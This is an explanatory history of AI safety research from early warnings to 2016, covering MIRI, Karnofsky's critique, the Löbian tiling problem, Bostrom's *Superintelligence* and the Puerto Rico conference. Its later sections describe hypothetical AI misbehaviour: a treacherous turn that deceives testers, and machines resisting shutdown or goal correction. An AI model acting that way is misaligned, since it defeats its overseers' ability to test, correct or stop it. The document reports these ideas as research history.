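# The development of AI safety research as a field since the 2010s

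## What AI safety research is, and how it began before 2010

AI safety research is work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including catastrophic harm. Its subjects range from chatbots that produce hate speech to the possibility that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves. In 2010 only a handful of people, most of them outside universities, worked on loss of control. By 2026 AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits all employed people to study the problem.

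Much of this work concerns alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the difficulty well before modern AI, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes as many bottles as it can, and the owner may go bankrupt with a large stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machinery works as programmed, but the owner's instruction left out the requirement that people would buy the bottles.

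A system's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from the goals it pursues, and capabilities research tries to increase them. The worry about catastrophe arises because a small error in a goal matters more as the system gets better at reaching it. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. If a superintelligence pursued the wrong goal, people might be unable to correct it. Some researchers therefore count superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

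### Which research counts

People disagree about which research belongs to AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest answer, the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition includes both studies of racial bias in face-analysis software and arguments about whether a future AI would seize power. It excludes ethical work with other aims, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over others through an algorithm, or on what justice requires for someone whom an algorithm has already wronged.

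Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice they often apply a narrower one. They cite definitions and mission statements. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined the field with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, gives the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilization as its reason for existing. Under this Catastrophic Conception, bias, privacy and misinformation become marginal topics. Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and works out how likely they are. That Engineering Conception would exclude most of the philosophical arguments with which the field began. The quotations establish that prominent people use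 the narrower definitions, but not how common the usage is, because the two philosophers chose the examples and didn't conduct a survey.

They give two arguments for the broad definition, one explanatory and one practical. The explanatory argument is that most technical safety work now consists of experiments on existing models, and that the same methods apply to small harms and large ones. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both. A definition restricted to future catastrophes would split up research that uses the same methods.

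The practical half of the argument is that a community which ranks projects by the harm they prevent will prevent more harm than one which rules some projects out in advance. Catastrophic risks might then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would keep its priority if it prevented enough harm to justify it, though they suspect that it would not. This half seems weaker, because it compares an ideal broad community, which ranks everything correctly, with narrow ones that exclude some projects from the start. A real community has to weigh measured harms today against a disputed probability of extinction, and someone who takes that probability seriously has a reason to want a separate field whose funding doesn't depend on winning that comparison every year. People can also object to one version of the field without rejecting the subject. *Views on AI aren't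 binary* (2023) distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, such as one that includes a contested view of AI's place in human history.

The choice of definition changes any count of the field's people, papers or money. The broad definition includes a large body of academic work on fairness, privacy and misinformation that the one limited to catastrophic risks leaves out. Even the narrow definition leaves some cases unclear. If two papers report similar experiments on the same kind of model but only one mentions future systems, a count by topic will include both, while a count by stated motive will include only one. Growth rates are also less reliable, because researchers may start to describe old work as safety work once the label brings funding or attention.

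### Warnings before there was a field

People worried that AI could cause a catastrophe long before there were any systems to test. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), includes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

Wiener had more concrete evidence. By 1960, checkers programs could adjust their strategy using records of earlier games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that a learning machine may find strategies its designers did not foresee, and may act so fast that they understand what it is doing too late to switch it off. His grimmest example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ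 from what the country really wants, the machine could win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire", but he gave no method for making sure.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, argued that machine intelligence might advance quickly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement. The assumption that each machine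 could keep designing a better one needs support, because the process could slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

Good wanted the machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this famous line usually leave out the condition. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" in the opening claim should be "extinction". Good now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

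The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles the bottle factory, but here the owner can no longer close it. It also illustrates that intelligence does not guarantee good intentions, since a brilliant machine may have no reason to prefer people to paperclips. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the study of existential risk a base in a university.

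### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The first organization devoted to AI safety was originally founded to bring about superintelligence sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer with no university training, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Singularity" referred to the upheaval that smarter-than-human minds would cause. Yudkowsky had come to the subject as a teenager. According to the New Statesman (2025), he left mainstream schooling early and discovered transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, through popular science and science fiction.

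Yudkowsky described what happened next in a series of essays in September 2008, now on the site Read the Sequences. They are a memoir written about six years after the main event, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years. A few documents from the time help check his account.

His early plan was to get any superintelligence at all, as fast as possible. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the argument he gave for it in 1997. Suppose that life has meaning with probability *p*, and that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of an action *a* is then

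*p* × *U*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

where *U*(*a*) is the action's value if life does have meaning. The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice, and we should act as though life has meaning. Humans have failed for millennia to work out what the meaning is. We should therefore build a mind that can. Anyone who objects that the machine would kill everybody must think either that killing everybody is right, or that nothing is right, in which case there is nothing wrong with building it.

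Yudkowsky later noted that the cancellation works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so it doesn't depend on meaninglessness. His serious mistake was to assume, without noticing, that whatever reasoning would move every possible mind to act is what humans mean by "right".

Bostrom had challenged this assumption in a mailing-list exchange in December 1998. He doubted that being superintelligent implies being moral, and wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wrote that programmers should make the AI seek correct answers and leave the moral obligations to it. He already saw how dangerous it was to specify values, and took this as a reason not to try. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and described a machine that keeps people alive forever, in agony, because somebody wrote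 the definition too rigidly.

Yudkowsky writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first doubt about his project came in 2000 and seemed minor. Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless, which would give them a reason to oppose the project. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to deceive him. He began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine, which led to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long treatment of the design features that would make an AI benevolent. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he criticizes himself for keeping nearly all of his plan after giving up the belief it rested on, that AI could not be dangerous. The institute still meant to start coding as soon as it had the money.

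In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says with some embarrassment that his plan broke down in 2002 because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any intelligence behind it. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this third case helped him see that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process. The term helped because it doesn't suggest a person. If we imagine a machine that *wants* something, we half expect it to reconsider, or to notice that its programmers meant something else. An optimization process steers toward whatever outcomes its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) ranks highest, and the function can rank anything highest. When he looked again at his 1997 design, he concluded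 that, as far as it was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

The conclusion came from reasoning about a machine that nobody had built. It applies to other machines only to the extent that they also act single-mindedly on a fixed ranking of outcomes. Whether real AI systems would do so was an open question in 2002, and Yudkowsky had no system on which to test it.

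*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, late that year, he decided to stop and to say that he was not ready to write code. He lost standing among people who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, because they respected working programs and start-ups with funding. He also gave up his earlier argument that pausing for safety would make a project lose to others that don't care about safety. He now thought that being the most careful project was no protection if even that project would kill everyone.

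The AI researcher Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind in 2010, disagreed in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that began with safety was unlikely to finish first or affect the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that the two problems could not be separated: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Neither side fully answered the other. If Legg was right about the timing, one group's restraint would protect nobody unless its rivals copied it, but winning the race would not help if Yudkowsky was right about the danger.

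### LessWrong and effective altruism

Yudkowsky concluded from this that he had reasoned badly for six years while priding himself on reasoning well. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on how to think more accurately, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum he started so that others could write too. The people who gathered around LessWrong became known as the rationalist community. They try to assign probabilities to their beliefs and revise them when the evidence changes. Many of them came to share Yudkowsky's view of AI. Much of the early writing on alignment appeared on LessWrong rather than in academic journals, which later drew criticism.

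Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, developed separately and at first had little to do with AI. One of its roots is Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement took its name in 2011. Its way of comparing causes could lead people to focus on AI, because even a small cut in the risk of extinction would matter to everyone who might live afterwards. In 2009, though, the pledges went mainly to fighting poverty and disease in poor countries.

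## 2010 to 2013: a few researchers outside the universities

In 2010 the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) was the main organization concerned with controlling superintelligence, but it did little research on it. MIRI's *2013 in Review* recounts that Yudkowsky worked alone until 2004, and that from 2006 to early 2013 the institute put most of its effort into outreach, including LessWrong and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked the staff about their work, the projects they described included a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on topics such as diet and nutrition.

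The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) counted more than 30 research papers, most of which explained the problem or discussed strategy. For 2000 to 2012, MIRI could list little work on the technical question of how to design a safe AI: a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. Most readers found the institute's papers on its own website. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was writing a book on superintelligence, had better access to academic publishing. A second university group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was just starting at Cambridge.

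At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) also reports income of about $1.66 million from March 2013 to the following February. Three men gave slightly more than half of it: the programmer Jed McCaleb ($525,000, in a cryptocurrency), the investor Peter Thiel ($250,000) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype ($100,000). None of it came from grants. Of about 35 larger donors who told the institute how they had first heard of it, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and another four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who hadn't already spent time around effective altruism, the rationalist community or debates about existential risk.

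### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell with a colleague, took the subject seriously but was at first skeptical of the institute. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the topic, but that the institute was not a strong choice for a donor. He explained why in May 2012 in a long LessWrong essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make a catastrophe more likely.

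The institute wanted a theory of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose utility function is close enough to human values that people would be glad to see the AI maximize it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a team had built such an AI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. The proof could contain an error, or it could correctly prove the wrong property. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world, and the flaw might not show until the AI had already made large changes. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no experiments before the AI was switched on.

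Karnofsky also complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent and ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it with an explanation. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as they can in most software, they can leave the execution out. People could then use a very capable tool to study how to build a safe agent, and test their ideas along the way.

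In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that displaying a plan is not as simple as it sounds. If a system outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check this by looking at the sequence, so the designers will want plans and explanations that people understand. They then have to specify what a good explanation is, and they can get this wrong too. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and takes his own life, which ends the disease at no cost. To rule out such answers, the designers of a tool would need much the same skills as the designers of a Friendly agent. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without asking. Trading programs, for example, place orders within microseconds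 because waiting for human approval would cost too much.

Karnofsky responded by proposing a procedure based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it. People would question the program about the consequences, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only maximize something calculated from its own sensory data. Nobody knew how to give such a program a goal about the world outside its sensors, even in a very simple simulated universe.

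A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* wrote that in ordinary automation, you build something that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, you let it act with as little human input as possible. Companies later did much the same with language models. The first popular chatbots mostly answered questions, which fit Karnofsky's view that powerful AI could start out as a tool, but developers then turned the same kind of model into agents.

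Karnofsky also doubted that any theory written in 2012 would fit the AI that people eventually built. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, answered in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that a Friendly AI team would build up expertise, including on which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than blindly develop one approach. This is a reasonable defence of employing specialists, but in making it he conceded that the particular theories they were working on might be useless.

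The rest of the essay was about the organization. Karnofsky thought that claims as large as the institute's, if argued well, should have won more impressive supporters. People had pointed him to Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either endorsing the institute's specific views. Their talks at the Singularity Summit suggested that they disagreed. The institute did have some admirers in the industry. In an exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, who had told other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!"

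Karnofsky also objected that the staff believed they were unusually rational but lacked the achievements to show it, and that they spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget.

Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with most of the complaints about competence. He wrote in the comments that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization. The staff consolidated the bank accounts, with several people checking them, and began looking for a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books. Yudkowsky said in the comments under Muehlhauser's reply that the board had reported the theft even though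 it expected to lose donations by doing so.

Several of these reforms began before Karnofsky's essay appeared, so it can't have prompted all of them. In 2012 he advised against funding the institute, but Open Philanthropy, the funder he later led, had given it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### A new name and a turn to mathematics

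In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had warned against a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", since they could feel awkward working under it. A new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the rationality training. MIRI put most of the money from the sale into a fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

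The move to research dealt with one of Karnofsky's complaints, though MIRI (2013) justified it differently, arguing that more outreach might not achieve much and that Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. Within research, MIRI chose mathematics over strategy and philosophy because outsiders could join in. Someone who works on AI strategy has to accept several disputed assumptions first, while a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

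The result came from a week-long workshop in November 2012. MIRI (2013) lists four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. They developed a way for a logical system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. This partly gets around the limit set by a classic theorem, which shows that such systems cannot define truth for their own statements. MIRI took the result as a sign that small workshops, which cost about $5,000 each, were a cheap way to make progress.

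MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, attended by 35 researchers in all. Fifteen had doctorates, three were professors, and almost all were under 30. MIRI judged that it had published about as much work on Friendly AI that year as in all previous years combined, though the earlier total was small. The workshops helped it find two people it expected to hire, but they led to less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped. The most common complaints from the strong researchers he approached were that the work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

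### The tiling agents problem

One problem MIRI presented at the workshops concerned machines that build other machines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can build a successor with the same safeguards, which can build another, and so on, like a pattern of identical tiles. If AI improves itself recursively, a safeguard in the first machine is of little use unless later machines keep it.

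Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent first has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't do this by going through the successor's actions one at a time. The successor is meant to be cleverer than its parent, and a parent that could predict each of its choices would hardly need it. The parent has to argue in general terms:

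1. The successor will take an action only if there is a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. If there is a proof in *T* that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can establish the first line by inspecting the successor's design. But *T* cannot prove the second in general, even though the parent already relies on *T* for its own decisions. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if *T* can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true" for a statement φ, then *T* can already prove φ. If *T* could prove this conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

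The derivation is short. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in *T*", and assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. Now construct a sentence *L* that refers to itself and means "if there is a proof of *L*, then φ is true":

*L* ↔ (□*L* → φ).

- Suppose there is a proof of *L*. Then there is also a proof of what *L* means, □*L* → φ. *T* can also verify the proof of *L*, which gives a proof of □*L*. Together these give a proof of φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so *T* proves □*L* → □φ.
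- We assumed that *T* proves □φ → φ. Combining the two, *T* proves □*L* → φ.
- That is exactly what *L* means, so *T* has proved *L*.
- Since *T* has proved *L*, it can also prove □*L*. From □*L* and □*L* → φ it then proves φ.

The obvious solution, giving the parent a stronger system than its successor, works for only a limited number of generations. Let *T*+1 be *T* with the added assumption that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*+2 be *T*+1 with the same assumption about *T*+1, and so on. An agent using *T*+2 can approve a successor that uses *T*+1, which can approve one that uses *T*. The chain ends there, and starting from *T*+100 only makes it longer.

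An agent meant to produce more capable successors would also give each one a weaker form of mathematical reasoning than the last. For example, in one mathematical game, a player cuts the heads off a hydra, which grows new ones. The standard axioms of arithmetic can prove, for any particular height of hydra, that the player will always win, but they cannot prove this for all heights at once. A system that assumes those axioms prove only truths can prove the general result.

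Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some ways around the problem, but none that anyone would want to build. One uses an infinite series of systems, each of which trusts the next on the condition that a certain number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each system can check the condition for any given number but cannot prove it for all numbers, which prevents the collapse that Löb's theorem would otherwise cause. But an agent using the first of these systems believes that set theory contains a contradiction. Another approach, which the researcher Benja Fallenstein worked on at the April 2013 workshop, puts an unknown number *k* into the system. The agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as *k* is above zero, and each act of trust lowers *k* by one. We can see from outside the system that *k* may be as large as we like, but it is unclear what *k* would mean to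 the agent.

The difficulty comes entirely from requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, but the 2025 paper sketches results for some that do. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Karnofsky that disaster was certain without any proofs, but he never thought a proof would guarantee safety, and said only that an AI with provably stable self-modification "might work". This approach assumes that designers will understand their AI well enough to prove things about it. The neural networks that soon came to dominate the field learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can write out their reasoning as a list of axioms. MIRI later came to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

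### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when few academics would admit to having that goal. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience. He met Legg at University College London, where both were doing research.

Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether safety could come before a concrete design, worried about the same outcome. Near the end of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), supervised by Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. He still went on building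 it, which fits the position he had taken against Yudkowsky.

The two organizations also shared backers. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel and Tallinn both invested in DeepMind while donating to the institute. Karnofsky had noticed that Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits poorly with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. But people who expected human-level AI within a few decades had reason to find it both promising and frightening, and in 2010 there were few enough of them to meet at one conference.

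MIRI continued to consult people from these circles. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, whom MIRI's notice of the meeting describes as members of the effective altruism community. In the transcript from Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky says his next task is to describe the open problems of Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies now building the most capable AI.

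## 2014 to 2016: AI safety enters machine learning

At the start of 2014, few people who built AI systems for a living had published anything on how humans might lose control of them. By the end of 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had done so. Part of the reason was fast progress in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that people write. A philosophy book, a conference in Puerto Rico and $10 million from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, also contributed.

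### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. Bostrom argues that once machines match human intelligence, they will probably far exceed it soon after, for much the same reason Good gave in 1965. The first superintelligence might then be so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and the future would depend on its goals.

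Bostrom had already set out two theses about those goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. This contradicts the young Yudkowsky's assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom can accept that moral truths exist, and even that they motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog commentary, found little difference between this argument and the one in the book.

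The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A sand-counting machine can count more sand if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if its designers did not make survival one of its goals. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a machine with a different goal would count less sand. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might rewrite its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

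Together the theses imply that we should not expect a superintelligence to be friendly by default, and that an unfriendly one would resist correction. The book adds a reason why testing might not reveal the problem. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a future in which smarter self-driving cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots hit fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A more general system then behaves perfectly in a closed test environment, its developers release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, cooperating is the best way to get what it wants, whatever that is. It need not have planned the betrayal from the start. An AI told to make its sponsor happy might be helpful until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the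 sponsor's brain.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not address how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal, so it cannot be used to judge how likely a bad goal is. The treacherous turn has a different weakness. A safe machine and a deceptive one could both behave well in tests, so a skeptic could fairly ask what evidence would count against the worry.

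The book reached people the Singularity Institute's papers had not. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it the next year, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had read on the risks. The book's fame also had drawbacks. Brundage complained in his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that people often misdescribed the views of both Bostrom and his admirers.

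### Puerto Rico

Jaan Tallinn, who had backed both MIRI and DeepMind, helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark as its president. On 2 January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend. No journalists attended, and participants agreed not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizing committee included DeepMind's three founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

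Most of the programme was about jobs, law and when human-level AI might arrive. One afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panel included Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, who had argued with each other about the subject in a comment section in 2008.

The participants' discussions contributed to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped to fund the conference, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 people had signed by 11 January. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put the eventual total at over 8,000 in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which describes the research the letter called for.

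"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" includes unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars among its short-term priorities. It divides the short-term work for computer scientists into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking whether engineers built the system right, and validity means checking whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can pass the first check and fail the second, by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Security covers protection against attackers, and control covers what people can do after they find that they built the wrong system.

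The long-term list applies the same four headings to machines that outperform people at most mental tasks. Under verification, it includes the problem of a machine that must trust its successors, which MIRI's workshops had studied. The list thus presented MIRI's concerns as a continuation of ordinary engineering. This made the letter easy to sign. Even someone who only wanted safer cars had no reason to refuse, so the signatures are hard to interpret. Russell and colleagues quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who were skeptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. Later surveys asked AI researchers about the risk directly.

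Musk gave the institute $10 million on 15 January. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) credits the letter, which had shown Musk how many leading researchers agreed. The letter can't have been the only cause, given what Musk had written about AI the summer before. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and in July 2015 the institute chose 37 projects to share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk paid for most of this. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, an early grant in what became a much larger programme.

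The $7 million in grants was more than four times MIRI's income in its 2013 fundraising year, and most of it went to people who had never worked with MIRI. The grants averaged a little under $200,000. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received one for AI systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the main association of AI researchers, received one to study how a learning system can notice that it faces a situation its designers did not foresee. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received one for work on aligning superintelligent systems. The largest grant, $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a much smaller grant of $49,310 for a forecasting project, enough to pay one part-time researcher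 for about a year.

Tegmark told Carrier Management (2015) that all previous investment had gone into making AI more intelligent, and that this was the first investment in managing it. Tallinn and Thiel had already given money to MIRI, but no earlier programme had offered university computer scientists funding for this work on a similar scale.

### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Many researchers thought the discussion was premature. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known statement of this view in a February 2015 interview. In Jezebel's later copy of the interview, *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. He said people may settle Mars one day, and centuries later it may be crowded and polluted, but "it's just not productive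 to work on that right now."

Ng had technical reasons for thinking human-level AI was far off. English-to-Chinese translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people. He inferred that the brain learns very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He thought a malicious AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and worried more that automation would displace workers faster than industrialization had. According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference a year later that he didn't object to committees on killer robots but did not want to be on one.

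Within a few years, neural networks trained on even more text translated much better, though they still needed far more text than a human does. Ng was right that the methods of 2015 were inefficient, but that inefficiency was a poor guide to what later systems could do.

Russell and colleagues had already answered the general objection in the document behind the open letter. They argued that experts can be badly wrong about what is far away. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They also argued that a modest research budget can be justified without a high probability of success in building advanced AI, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

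Russell replied to Ng by name in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start working on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start. He also thought Ng's comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

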